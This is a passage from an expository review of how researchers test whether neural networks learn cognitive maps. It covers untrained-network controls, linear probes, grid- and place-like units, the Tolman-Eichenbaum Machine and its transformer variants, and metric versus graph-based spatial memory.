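In its early layers, an untrained network of this kind would capture only short distances in a maze. After one layer, two cells have similar vectors only if they are neighbours or share a neighbour, which holds for 502 of the 4,950 pairs. The vectors of all other pairs are about equally far apart. Each further layer extends this range by two steps, so the vectors of opposite corners draw on none of the same cells until the ninth layer. Kipf and Welling found that GCNs with more than seven layers can be hard to train unless extra connections carry each layer's input forward. A researcher should therefore measure the correlation in several layers and compare each with the same layer of an untrained network.

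*Graph Neural Networks can Recover the Hidden Features Solely from the Graph Structure* (Sato, 2023) gives some reason to think that a trained network could succeed. Sato proved that graph networks can recover hidden positions from connections alone, up to rotation, reflection and shifts. The proof assumes that nodes gain neighbours as the graph grows, without limit, but a maze cell never has more than four. Sato also found that standard architectures recovered the positions poorly and that a specially designed one did much better. A low score without coordinates could therefore be due to the architecture. If the trained network scored well above the untrained one, that would be good evidence of a learned map.

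The remaining control is to compare latent distance with path distance in mazes with walls, holding Euclidean distance fixed. An untrained layer would also slightly reflect the walls in this test. If a wall separates two interior cells, each drops out of the other's average, and both shift a quarter of a cell away from the wall. The distance between them grows from 1 to 1.5, whether the path around the wall takes three moves or thirty. A network that had learned the maze's layout would place the two cells farther apart when that path is longer.

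## Decoded position, place-like units and untrained networks

Untrained controls matter just as much for two other common kinds of evidence, because networks with random weights can produce both. Researchers decode an agent's position from a network's latent vectors, or they show that some of the network's units respond to places as neurons in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex do.

### What a linear probe measures

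A linear probe is a decoder that calculates

ŷ = Wh + b,

where h is a latent vector and ŷ is the predicted position. The researcher chooses the weights W and the offset b to minimise

Σ ‖yᵢ − Whᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖², summed over the vectors used for fitting,

where yᵢ is the true position and λ sets a penalty on large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting noise. The network itself does not change.

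A probe can decode position even if the latent space has a very different geometry from the room. It can give irrelevant numbers zero weight, as in the earlier example of a vector with 510 of them, and undo any stretch or shear. If every latent vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A, the latent-distance correlation may fall sharply, but an unpenalised probe can make exactly the same predictions by changing its weights from W to WA⁻¹.

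A linear probe can also fail to decode position from a good map. In the six-cell corridor described earlier, if a network counts moves from cell 1, its latent distances match path distances perfectly. But the corridor doubles back, so as the count increases, the column number rises from 1 to 3 and then falls back to 1. The best straight-line fit is flat, so the probe predicts the middle column for every cell.

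The score means little unless the researcher tests the probe on places it was not fitted on. With 512 weights per coordinate and only 100 vectors, one for each cell, a probe can usually fit any set of positions exactly, including random ones. Testing on new visits to the same cells is not enough, because the probe may only be mapping each cell's vectors to the coordinates used in fitting. To check for this with a control task, the researcher assigns each cell the coordinates of another cell, chosen at random, and fits the probe again. If the probe does as well on new visits with the scrambled coordinates, the original score showed only that the latent vectors distinguish the cells.

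Nothing can predict the scrambled coordinates of held-out cells, so a good score on held-out cells with their true coordinates requires latent vectors that change with position in some orderly way. Many inputs already change this way, including camera images and the coordinates given to Manir and Oates's maze network. Researchers therefore need an untrained control here too, and should credit training only with the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores. Wijmans and colleagues used such a control for the memory of their blind agents.

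### Place-like units in networks that recognise objects

Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, applied these methods to three networks designed to recognise objects rather than to navigate: two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer. They tested each network both with its trained weights and with random ones. For the input, they built a virtual laboratory and placed a camera at 289 points in a 17-by-17 grid on part of the floor. The camera took 24 pictures at each point, turning 15 degrees each time, for a total of 6,936.

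Linear probes then predicted the camera's coordinates, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. The probes were fitted on 30% of the points and tested on the rest, where their errors were much smaller than those of random guesses or a constant guess, such as the middle of the area. This was true for every network, trained or untrained, although VGG-16 did better with its trained weights. The networks processed one picture at a time, so the position information could not have come from tracking the camera's movements.

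The result is less surprising than it may sound, because pictures from nearby points look alike and a random network tends to turn similar pictures into similar vectors. If the probe is fitted on a random 30% of the points, about 94% of the held-out points away from the edges have at least one fitted point among their eight neighbours, so the probe mostly interpolates. Holding out a whole corner of the area would be a harder test. Fitting a probe directly to the pixels would show whether the networks make position easier to decode than it already was from the pictures.

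Luo and colleagues also looked for single units that resemble the brain's spatial cells. They identified place cells by the number, size and strength of the areas where a unit was active, and head-direction cells by how strongly a unit's activity depended on heading. A border cell had to be considerably more active near one wall than away from the walls. Many units in both early and late layers met these criteria, and most responded to more than one spatial property. Untrained networks also contained such units.

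To test whether decoding depended on these units, the researchers removed the highest-scoring ones and fitted new probes to the rest. The errors hardly changed, even after a large share of the units had been removed, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest probe weights impaired decoding more, but some decoding was still possible. Luo and colleagues conclude that spatial cell types may be inevitable in complex networks and unnecessary for spatial cognition.

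Three reviewers for the journal eLife found the work interesting, but two thought the conclusions went too far. One objected that the units do not resemble real cells closely enough. Most of the spatially tuned units also depended on heading, unlike many cells in the hippocampus, and the head-direction units varied with position, which suggests that they responded to particular visual features. Another pointed out that spatial cells in rodents keep working in darkness, when these networks would have no useful input.

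The reviewers also questioned what the removal test shows. One argued that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is not navigation, and wanted to see whether disabling the tuned units in a network that performs a navigation task makes it perform worse. This reviewer also argued that finding a null model is not enough, because Luo and colleagues would also have to show that real spatial cells are no better than the model's units. A third reviewer thought that fitting the probes with spatial errors had in effect turned the networks into navigation systems.

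In their response, Luo and colleagues say they are offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. They defend linear probes as standard practice in neuroscience and note that untrained networks gave similar results. They also planned to blur the pictures to match rodent vision and to vary the environment.

The reviewers are right about the brain, because neuroscientists have manipulated spatial cells as well as recorded them, and a random network that meets fairly loose criteria does little to undermine that work. The results do more damage to claims about artificial networks. Luo and colleagues took their criteria for head-direction and border cells from Banino and colleagues' well-known study of a navigation network, and found that networks that had never navigated also met those criteria.

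### Grid-like units and the choice of target

Luo and colleagues did not report any grid cells, whose regular pattern seems harder to produce by accident. Many neuroscientists think grid cells support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. If networks trained only on path integration developed grid cells, that would suggest grid cells are a natural solution to the problem.

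Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported the first result of this kind. Their network of 100 recurrent units received a simulated animal's speed and direction at each step and learned to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Some units became active at points on a regular lattice, and others became active along a wall or in parallel bands. The lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular only in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Real grid cells, however, often have triangular lattices even in square arenas. The grid-like units also appeared only when the researchers added noise, set the speed to zero much of the time and penalised activity.

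In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, re-examined these units using grid scores, which are high if a unit's activity pattern matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees but not by 30. The units scored no higher than random noise that had been blurred until neighbouring points had similar values. Blurred noise consists of blobs of roughly equal size, and some of them form a rough hexagon by chance.

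Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons by requiring the units' activity to be zero or positive and training the network to report its position through simulated place cells with an inhibited surround. Each of these cells has a positive peak at one place and negative values in a ring around it. The same two conditions gave hexagons in three different architectures, one of which received place-cell activity directly and did no path integration.

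Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), had already argued that such results depend on the researchers' choices and not on path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network needed only one unit with a grid score above 0.8 to be counted as having them. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop them, nor did networks trained on place cells with a simple bell-shaped response. In practice, grids required a particular target called a difference of softmaxes, which is roughly a narrow bell curve minus a broad one, scaled so that the total is zero.

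The mathematics of this target explains why it produces grids. Any spatial pattern can be broken down into ripples. If the two bell curves have widths σ₁ and σ₂, with σ₁ smaller, the strength of a ripple with frequency k in the target is proportional to

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2).

This is zero at k = 0 and reaches its maximum at k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²). For widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the strongest ripple repeats about every 78 centimetres. A hidden layer that must reproduce the target efficiently will favour ripples of about this wavelength, and three of them crossing at 60 degrees form a hexagonal grid. A single bell curve is strongest at k = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity, so it favours no particular spacing.

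Doubling both widths doubles the spacing of the ripples. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width of the target also set the grid spacing in trained networks, so the spacing is not a prediction about the brain. Almost all of their networks had grids with only one spacing, whereas a rodent has several groups of grid cells, called modules, whose spacings differ by a factor of about 1.4. When they made the simulated place cells more realistic, with several fields of various sizes, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared.

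*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) quotes and answers a 2022 reply by Sorscher and colleagues. Sorscher and colleagues treated the criticism as a charge of undisclosed fine-tuning and maintained that the existing theory already explained when grids appear. They also reported that grids survive changes in the target's width between 11 and 13 centimetres. Testing a wider range, from 8 to 20 centimetres, Schaeffer and colleagues again found that the grids were highly sensitive to width, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

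Sorscher and colleagues also claimed in their reply that simple bell-shaped targets can produce lattices, and they released code that produced square ones. That code used a more complicated network and switched off half of the relevant units at random during training, a technique called dropout. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced or removed the dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network could still path-integrate.

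Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise the 2023 paper's presentation because its highlights, summary and introduction do not mention how much depends on the target. The criticism is fair, although the "In brief" text on the first page does call centre-surround outputs essential.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and do not fully side with either group. They do not think sensitivity to parameters is a fatal problem, because the brain might use the parameters that work. They are more concerned about the training target, because recorded place cells fit a simple bell curve better than a curve with an inhibited surround.

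They still think path integration helps explain a different property of grid cells, the alignment of their grids. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagons, but different units' grids are rotated relative to one another, often by about 30 degrees. In the brain, the patterns of grid cells in the same module are mostly shifted copies of one another. This makes path integration easy because, if one cell is active and the animal takes a step north, the next cell to become active is always the same one, wherever the animal is. Adding path integration to the models aligns their grids. Aligned grids are therefore better evidence of path integration than hexagons alone.

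Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grids emerge robustly from the combination of path integration, an accurate code for position, and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. They know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge without being built in. One is their own, and the other comes from a group that includes Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete. Both use a training objective that stops rewarding the network for separating places that are already easy to tell apart.

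### Grid and place units from predicting observations

A more recent model has no hand-designed target. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network of 2,048 units to predict its next sensory observation. Its inputs were the current observation, with noise added and some values hidden, and the animal's speed and change of heading. It received no coordinates or simulated place cells. Half of the units received these inputs directly, and the other half received signals only from within the network. Each unit could either excite or inhibit others, but not both, a constraint known as Dale's law.

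After training, the network had 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like units with grid scores above 0.3. Most of the grid-like units received no direct input. Place-like units appeared before grid-like units during training, as place cells appear before grid cells in young rats. When the researchers trained the network in a maze of parallel corridors, the grids broke into separate pieces, which also happens in rats.

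The number of place-like units varied less across ten random seeds (299.4 ± 4.9) than the number of grid-like units (30.0 ± 19.2). Wang and colleagues also report that grid and place cells coexist across 1,000 training configurations, but for that comparison they lowered the grid-score threshold to 0.1. In the main network, the lower threshold raises the count of grid-like units from 58 to 542, including units whose patterns are distorted near the walls. A comparison with blurred noise would be especially useful at this threshold.

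Design choices still strongly affect the results. Without Dale's law, the number of grid-like units among those receiving no direct input fell from 58 to 3. When the researchers let the network learn an offset for each unit's activity, no grid-like units remained, but place-like units still formed. Removing the movement signal did not eliminate either type, probably because successive observations already reveal how the animal is moving. The simulated observations were also designed to vary smoothly across the arena, so they contained some spatial order from the start, as Luo and colleagues' pictures did.

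The model therefore avoids the objection that researchers put grids into the target, but its grids may still depend on particular architectural choices. The model also has only one grid module.

### From brain-like units to a cognitive map

Arguing from units like these to a cognitive map requires four premises:

1. The units respond to space in the same way as the brain's spatial cells.
2. The network developed these responses by learning its task.
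3. In the brain, cells with these responses are part of a cognitive map.
4. Units with the same responses do the same job in the network.

The resemblance is weak in Cueva and Wei's square lattices and in Banino and colleagues' noise-like patterns. Comparing whole networks with recordings does not necessarily help. An earlier study predicted the activity of neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex from path-integrating networks almost as well as from other mice. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects how many dimensions the networks' activity occupies. They measured this with the participation ratio,

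(Σλᵣ)² / Σλᵣ²,

where λᵣ is the variance along the r-th principal direction. If activity varies equally in ten directions, the ratio is 10. Networks with higher ratios predicted the neurons better, as expected if more dimensions simply give a linear model more to work with. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that this correlation is not yet strong evidence.

Luo and colleagues' untrained networks do not meet the premise about learning, because their place-like units existed without any training. Networks trained on a difference of softmaxes learned their grids, but from a target that already favoured a particular spacing, so the grids are weak evidence of what path integration requires. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) also reports grid patterns in networks trained on non-spatial tasks, and presents them as a universal way of representing information. If that is right,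 grids are not a reliable sign that a network represents space. Wang and colleagues' network fits the premise about learning better, because its units developed during training without a spatial target.

The premise about the brain is plausible but not settled. Dorrell and Whittington cite experiments in which damage to the entorhinal cortex impaired path integration, and a mouse experiment that disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact. Reviewers replied that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that the results have other explanations. Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated the experimental evidence, but they still think the evidence as a whole favours path integration.

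Even if grid cells support path integration, path integration alone does not provide a cognitive map, because coordinates do not show which places are connected. Cueva and Wei, Sorscher and colleagues, and Schaeffer and colleagues all trained their networks in open arenas, with no walls to navigate around. Wang and colleagues used walls and corridors, but their network predicts observations and does not choose routes.

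The last premise, that similar units serve similar functions, fails in some networks whose grids look convincing. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies in which standard recurrent networks could still path-integrate without their grid units. Band-like units seemed to perform the path integration instead. According to a later analysis they cite, the band-like units track movement along two separate directions, and the network then builds grid units from them because its training objective rewards grids.

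## The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

Checking whether a network can work out something that requires a map is a more direct test for a map than examining what the network's units look like. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) presents a model built around such a test. The model, TEM, is named after Tolman and the neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum, who studied how the hippocampus stores memories of relations between things. TEM is both a theory of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex and an artificial network that learns a task.

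TEM must predict its next observation as it wanders over an environment graph. Each cell holds one of 45 objects, placed at random, and a program picks TEM's moves. At each step, TEM receives only the object in its current cell and a label for the next move, such as "north". The square grids have 64 to 121 cells, so the observations are aliased, meaning that many objects appear in more than one cell.

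TEM receives no coordinates. Whittington and colleagues chose random objects so that neighbouring locations would look no more alike than distant ones. In Luo and colleagues' virtual laboratory, by contrast, camera pictures from neighbouring locations do look more alike. Any spatial order in TEM's latent vectors therefore has to come from the moves.

### Structure in slow weights, content in fast ones

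Objects are in different places in every environment, but going north and then south always leads back to the same position. TEM represents these two kinds of knowledge separately. Its structural code g is a latent vector for a position, and its sensory code x represents an object, each independently of the other. A third vector, p, records that a particular object is at a particular position.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) give the simplest form of the equations in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*. Each prediction takes four steps.

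1. Update the position from the move:

   gₜ₊₁ = σ(gₜ Wₐ)

Here gₜ is the structural code at time t, Wₐ is a separate table of learned weights for each move a, and σ is a simple nonlinear function.

2. Search the memory for that position:

   q = flatten(1ᵀ gₜ₊₁), then r = σ(q M)

M is the memory, a table of connection strengths. The query q combines the new position with a list of ones, which stands in for the unknown object. The retrieved memory is r.

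3. Read the object from r by adding up, for each element of the sensory code, all the entries that involve it. A small network turns the totals into a prediction.

4. Observe the real object xₜ₊₁ and store it with its position:

   pₜ₊₁ = flatten(xₜ₊₁ᵀ gₜ₊₁), then M ← M + pₜ₊₁ᵀ pₜ₊₁

   The product xᵀg multiplies every element of x by every element of g, and "flatten" writes the resulting table as one long list.

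In the full model, old memories fade slightly, and TEM stores only the part of each new memory that it did not predict. It repeats the search up to five times and runs five copies of the process in parallel, which can learn different spatial scales. Path integration accumulates errors, so TEM also uses its memory in reverse, looking up where the current object appeared before and correcting g accordingly. If the object is in several cells, the memory returns several candidates.

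The weights M change at every step, and TEM clears them when it enters a new environment. The weights Wₐ change slowly, through backpropagation of prediction errors, and carry over from one environment to the next. Training counts errors only in cells that TEM has visited before, because the object in a new cell is random and can't be predicted. TEM spent about 2,000 to 5,000 steps in each grid and typically needed 200 to 300 grids, or about 50,000 weight updates, to learn the task fully.

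### The fourth side of a square

Suppose an agent using a trained TEM enters a new environment and sees a lamp. It moves north and sees a cup, east and sees a book, and south and sees a key. It then moves west, across a link it has never crossed.

Four numbers are enough for a structural code in this example. The first two mark the western or eastern column, and the last two mark the southern or northern row.

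| Move | Object | Structural code |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | lamp | 1 0 1 0 |
| north | cup | 1 0 0 1 |
| east | book | 0 1 0 1 |
| south | key | 0 1 1 0 |
| west | ? | 1 0 1 0 |

The weights for north and south swap the last two numbers, and those for east and west swap the first two. After the move west, the code is the same as at the start. A larger grid needs longer codes and different weights for opposite moves.

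TEM now searches its memory with this code, which shares two 1s with the stored code for the lamp, one each with those for the cup and the key, and none with that for the book. Each memory contributes in proportion to its match, so the result contains twice as much lamp as cup or key and no book, and TEM predicts the lamp.

A learner that only remembers transitions cannot predict that the lamp is west of the key in the new environment. It has stored "north from the lamp is the cup" and two other transitions like it, but it has no entry for going west from the key, and in an arbitrary graph that move could lead anywhere. TEM can make the prediction only because Wₐ already contains the rule that one step each north, east, south and west leads back to the start. TEM learned this rule in other environments, and could not have memorised it as a fact about lamps and keys because the objects changed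 places every time.

The rule greatly reduces the exploration TEM needs. A walk of 99 moves can visit every cell of a 10-by-10 grid, but it leaves at least 81 of the 180 links between cells uncrossed. TEM can predict what lies across each uncrossed link, while the other learner would have to try them all.

However, the training grids had no walls. If someone put a wall between the key and the lamp, the same calculation would still give the lamp as the object to the west, because TEM's rule represents the relative positions of places but not whether the path between them is blocked.

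### Predictions, firing maps and remapping

Whittington and colleagues tested TEM on these first-time transitions, in which it returns to a known cell by a new link. It predicted the objects correctly, and its accuracy in a new environment rose with the share of cells it had visited rather than the share of links it had crossed. A random guess among 45 objects would be right about 2% of the time. The ability came from training, since early on, after only a few environments, TEM needed many visits to a cell before it could remember what was there.

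TEM also passed this test on a non-spatial task. In family trees of 15 or 31 people, it received names and ten kinds of relation instead of objects and moves. After learning that Bob is Cat's brother and that Cat is Fran's mother, it identified Fran as Bob's niece without having seen that link.

The researchers mapped each unit's activity by averaging it over visits to each location. Many structural units formed grids at several spacings, and others formed bands. The grids were sometimes hexagonal and sometimes square, even in worlds with hexagonal symmetry, so TEM does not explain why the brain's grids are hexagonal. The units in p, which fire only when position and object both match, looked like place cells.

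Other firing patterns depended on how the agent moved. When the agent lingered near the edges, TEM developed units like border cells. When the agent tended to head for certain objects, TEM developed units that fired at a fixed distance and direction from any such object. In this experiment, however, the researchers also gave TEM a signal when the agent had reached one of the objects.

When the objects changed places between environments, two grid units that had been active at neighbouring locations remained active at neighbouring locations, while the place-like units became active at new locations and largely lost their spatial relations to one another. Neuroscientists see the same difference between real grid and place cells, and call the change in place cells remapping. The difference arises in TEM because the grid units (g) depend only on structure, while the place-like units (p) depend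 on both structure and content.

TEM also predicts that remapping is not completely random. A place-like unit needs input from its grid unit, so its firing field should move to another spot where that grid unit is active. Whittington and colleagues tested this in existing recordings from seven rats in two boxes that looked and smelled different, and from four mice in a real and a virtual box. For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, they measured how strongly the grid cell fired at the place cell's peak, then correlated these values between the two environments.

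| Data | Pairs of cells | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 115 | 0.322 |
| Mice | 64 | 0.273 |
| TEM | – | 0.31 |

Both animal correlations were significant compared with shuffled place cells. They were weak, explaining at most about a tenth of the variation, but TEM's own correlation was equally weak, probably because each of its place-like units can depend on several grids of different spacing. Looser criteria for choosing cells gave higher correlations, 0.63 in rats and 0.544 in mice, but these are less convincing because a grid cell that fires strongly everywhere will have high values in both boxes. The stricter analysis avoids this problem by replacing each grid cell's recorded activity with an idealised grid. A second measure, based on the distance from a place cell's peak to the nearest grid peak, was significant in rats but not in mice.

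TEM also reproduces cell activity in a task that involves more than space. In an experiment by other researchers, mice ran laps of a track and received a reward every fourth lap. Some hippocampal cells fired at one spot, but only on one of the four laps. TEM developed units like these when it learned to predict a special observation every four laps. It also developed structural units that track the lap, and so predicts similar cells in the entorhinal cortex, where the researchers had not recorded.

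### A good map with a correlation near zero

First-time transitions and latent-distance correlations test different properties. To make correct predictions, TEM needs a structural code that differs between locations and stays the same for each location whichever route TEM takes to it. TEM can meet both requirements without giving distant locations distant codes.

With a grid-like code, a network can keep track of its position perfectly even if latent distances don't match path distances. For example, each cell in a corridor of 20 could be represented by two clock hands, one that goes round once every 4 cells and one that goes round once every 5. The cell's latent vector holds four numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of both hands. Every cell has its own vector, and the same pair of rotations leads from each cell to the next, so a network could use this code to track its position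 without error. But each hand returns to the same position every few cells, so distant cells can have similar vectors. Cells that are 2 apart have a latent distance of 2.76, while cells that are 16 apart have one of 1.18. Over all 190 pairs, the Pearson correlation between latent distance and path distance is −0.09.

This network has no coherent map by Manir and Oates's criterion. But repeating codes can use fewer cells, as Dorrell and Whittington explain. One place cell per position would require 20 cells for this corridor, while two repeating groups of 4 and 5 cells can distinguish all 20 positions with 9 cells in total.

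Conversely, a layer that passes coordinates along can have a correlation close to 1 without having any rule for how a move changes them. For a model like TEM, a better geometric test is whether different routes to the same cell produce the same code, and whether each move changes the code in the same way everywhere.

### The transformer version

Whittington, Warren and Behrens noticed that TEM's memory search closely resembles attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. Attention compares each item's query with the key of every other item, then averages the other items' values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The transformer also needs a position encoding for each item, usually a fixed pattern that marks its place in the sequence.

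Their version, TEM-t, makes three changes to a transformer. The position encoding e depends on the moves, through the same kind of rule as TEM's structural code:

eₜ₊₁ = σ(eₜ Wₐ)

Queries and keys come only from the position encodings, and values come only from the observations. Each prediction can use only what the agent has already seen. A walk around a square ends with the same position encoding it started with, whereas a standard transformer would give the first and fifth items different encodings.

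The link to TEM comes from writing out the search. M is a sum of stored memories, so

q M = Σ (q · pₛ) pₛ, summed over earlier times s.

Because the query contains only a position, the match q · pₛ depends on g · gₛ, the similarity between the new position and the old one. The retrieved observation is then

- in TEM: α Σ (g · gₛ) xₛ
- in TEM-t: Σ softmax(e · eₛ / √d) xₛ

where α is a constant, d is the length of the keys, and softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. For the square, softmax without the division by √d would turn the similarities 2, 1, 0 and 1 into weights of 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. If the network learned codes whose similarities were three times as large, the lamp's weight would rise to 0.91.

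The equivalence is approximate. It holds for one round of TEM's search without the nonlinear function, and it assumes that TEM learns to give all memories equal strength. It also applies only to transformers whose position encodings depend on the moves taken. Ordinary transformers lack such encodings, so the result does not suggest that the maze-solving transformers of Spies and colleagues contain a map of this kind. Whittington, Warren and Behrens base their comparison between transformers and the brain on the mathematical relation between the two models, not on the grid-like units found in both transformers and the brain. Neuroscientists designed one of these models, TEM, to describe the hippocampus.

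TEM-t learned to predict first-time transitions from far fewer examples than TEM. The researchers stopped training both models after 20,000 updates, although TEM can need 50,000, and they had not optimised TEM's code for speed. They therefore do not call the comparison fair, but they describe the difference as stark.

TEM-t also has place-like units, but they follow almost directly from its design. The model keeps one unit for each stored memory and adds a memory only for a new combination of object and position. Since softmax favours the best match, each unit is active mainly around one location. These units also remap at random, unlike the cells in the recordings. The researchers suggest that a separate group of hippocampal cells inherits the grid code and accounts for the preserved relations.

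### TEM and the maze GCN

Manir and Oates's network and TEM both learn from grids of about 100 cells, but they solve almost opposite problems.

| | Maze GCN | TEM |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The whole graph, with coordinates for every cell | One object and one move at a time |
| What it has to work out | Which cells are on the shortest path | Where it is, and when two routes meet |
| What changes in a new environment | A controller replaces or corrects the weights | The fast memory fills with new objects |
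| Success | Correct path labels | Correct prediction of the next object |
| Main evidence of a map | Latent distances match grid distances | Correct predictions across new links |

The GCN starts with the positions that TEM has to construct, so even an untrained layer could score well on the latent-distance correlation. An untrained TEM would fail its own test, because random weights for north, east, south and west would almost never return g to its starting value. TEM's result is therefore much better evidence than the GCN's that training produced the map.

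But the GCN has to handle walls and find a path, while TEM does neither. TEM uses its structural code to make predictions, so the code does more than contain spatial information, but the experiments do not test whether TEM could use it to choose a route or a detour.

TEM's input also makes the task easier, because the label "north" means the same direction everywhere and TEM does not have to infer its heading. A short program could solve the grid task with two counters, for steps north and east, and a list of the observation at each pair of counts. TEM had to learn something equivalent to those counters from arbitrary labels that did not indicate that north and south are opposites.

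### Objections, and models from 2025 and 2026

One objection is that the researchers built the answer into the model. TEM has separate parts for structure and content, a memory that binds them, and parallel streams designed to encourage different scales. Whittington and colleagues reply that they chose the architecture but the network learned all its codes, and that the asymmetries between streams speed up learning without affecting accuracy. This is a good defence of the grid-like units and of the rule that the moves around a square cancel out, but not of the separation between structure and content. TEM shows that a network with this division can learn reusable structure, but not that an ordinary network would divide its knowledge this way.

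*Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026) raises a biological version of the objection. TEM's structural part is an ordinary recurrent network trained by backpropagation, so it doesn't explain how real grid cells could carry out the same computation. Whittington and colleagues had already said that TEM describes what the brain computes and is not biophysically realistic.

Another objection is that TEM's designers specify in advance which inputs are moves. In *MapFormers*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) instead gave transformers a single unlabelled stream of alternating moves and objects. Each item rotates the position encoding by an amount that the network learns. In networks trained on grids, objects produced almost no rotation and opposite moves produced opposite rotations, so the networks had learned which items were moves.

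The accuracies below are for cells the agent had visited before. The larger grids were 128 cells wide instead of 64, with longer walks and more empty cells.

| Network | Training conditions | Larger grids |
|---|---|---|
| MapFormer, two directions of movement | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MapFormer, one direction of movement | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Standard transformer, four layers | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The MapFormer that could represent movement in only one dimension did much worse, which is good evidence that the other MapFormer relied on its two-dimensional code. But the standard transformer scored 0.82, so a network can predict many of these returns without tracking its position, perhaps because the agent often steps back the way it came. First-time transitions are a stricter test. Rambaud and colleagues did not run TEM for comparison because it must process moves one at a time and needs to know them in advance.

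The fast version of MapFormers also replaces one built-in assumption with another, that the order of moves does not matter. It adds up rotations, and a sum is the same in any order. Moves north, east, south and west therefore cancel once the network learns which moves are opposites, whereas TEM also had to learn that order does not matter. Order does matter in a family tree, since a parent's sibling is an aunt or uncle but a sibling's parent is a parent. MapFormers can learn such relations too, but only by working step by step, as TEM does.

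Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Abstraction and Generalization in a Hippocampal-Entorhinal Inspired World Model*, present a model that does not need labelled moves. It watches videos of people handling objects and infers a "move" from the change between successive structural codes. It then applied what it had learned to rotating objects it had never seen. In a UMAP plot, the path for an object that looks the same after half a turn went round the same loop twice per rotation. This extends the separation of structure from content to real images, but it concerns how objects change, not where places are. Zhang and colleagues also say that TEM has to relearn its abstract maps in each environment. This is wrong for environments that share a structure, because TEM clears its memory of objects but keeps the weights that encode the map's rules. It needs new training only for a new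 type of graph.

The objection that TEM works only in small worlds is harder to answer within the original design, because its memory needs a unit for every combination of a sensory element and a structural element. Whittington and colleagues kept this to 400 units by compressing the 45 objects to 10 numbers and using only 40 of the 120 structural units. Without both reductions, there would be 5,400 units, and M would have about 29 million entries instead of 160,000. MapFormers' larger grids only partly address the objection, because a 256-step walk covers less than 2% of a 16,384-cell grid.

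In *Hippoformer*, Li, Cao and colleagues replaced the table M with a small network that learns quickly as the agent explores. They report that their model trains faster than TEM and predicts better in environments larger than those it was trained on. Grid-like units appeared again, which partly replicates the original result. But their spacing depended on how often the memory was updated, so here too the spacing reflects a design choice.

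*Hierarchical Spatiotemporal World Modeling with Content-Adaptive Spatial Addressing* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real navigation by training a transformer to predict camera images in simulated mazes and buildings. The model estimates how far each move has taken it and uses the resulting position to search its memory, much as TEM does. The training sequences were 320 images long. In mazes, after seeing 500 images, the model predicted the next 500 with a mean squared error of 0.0133, compared with 0.0281 for a standard transformer and 0.0159 for an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' model.

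This is good evidence that searching by position helps in larger and more realistic environments, but the model learns less of the map than TEM does. The researchers supply the true heading at every step and build the position code from waves in three directions, 120 degrees apart, as in a hexagonal grid. Training also pushes position codes together when two images taken at different times look nearly identical and face the same way. This makes sense where every place looks different, but where observations are aliased (different places look the same), it would merge places that a map has to keep apart.

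## Metric layouts, graphs and separately stored links

In TEM, moves north, east, south and west cancel out, so every place is treated as a position. A network could instead store only which places connect to which, or a set of separate facts such as "the library is east of the museum". All three forms can support navigation, but a measure that suits one can give badly wrong results for another. Psychologists have long debated a similar distinction in people.

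### Maps and graphs in human navigation

*Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* (Peer, Brunec and colleagues, 2021) reviews the debate over how people store spatial knowledge. One view is that people store a metric layout, which gives every place coordinates in a single frame. They can then work out the direction and distance between any two places, even if they have never travelled between them. The other view is that people store a graph, with places as nodes and paths as links, and no overall frame.

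A topological graph records only which places connect. The London Tube map, an example from *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, is roughly topological because it is not drawn to scale. A labelled graph adds local measurements, such as the length of each path and the angles between paths. Peer and colleagues reserve the term "cognitive map" for metric layouts, but a graph that lets someone find a detour also fits the broader definition.

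Spatial memories often violate Euclidean geometry. People tend to remember corners as closer to 90 degrees than they are, and the number of turns on a route distorts their estimates of distance. Suppose five streets of equal length enclose a block, and someone remembers every corner as a right angle. By these memories, walking four streets should lead back to the start, but the actual route has a fifth. No set of coordinates can fit all of these memories. A labelled graph can store them because it uses each label only locally, and the labels need not add up around a loop.

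Estimates of distance can also depend on the direction of travel. A latent-distance correlation cannot detect this in a network, because the distance between two latent vectors is the same in both directions.

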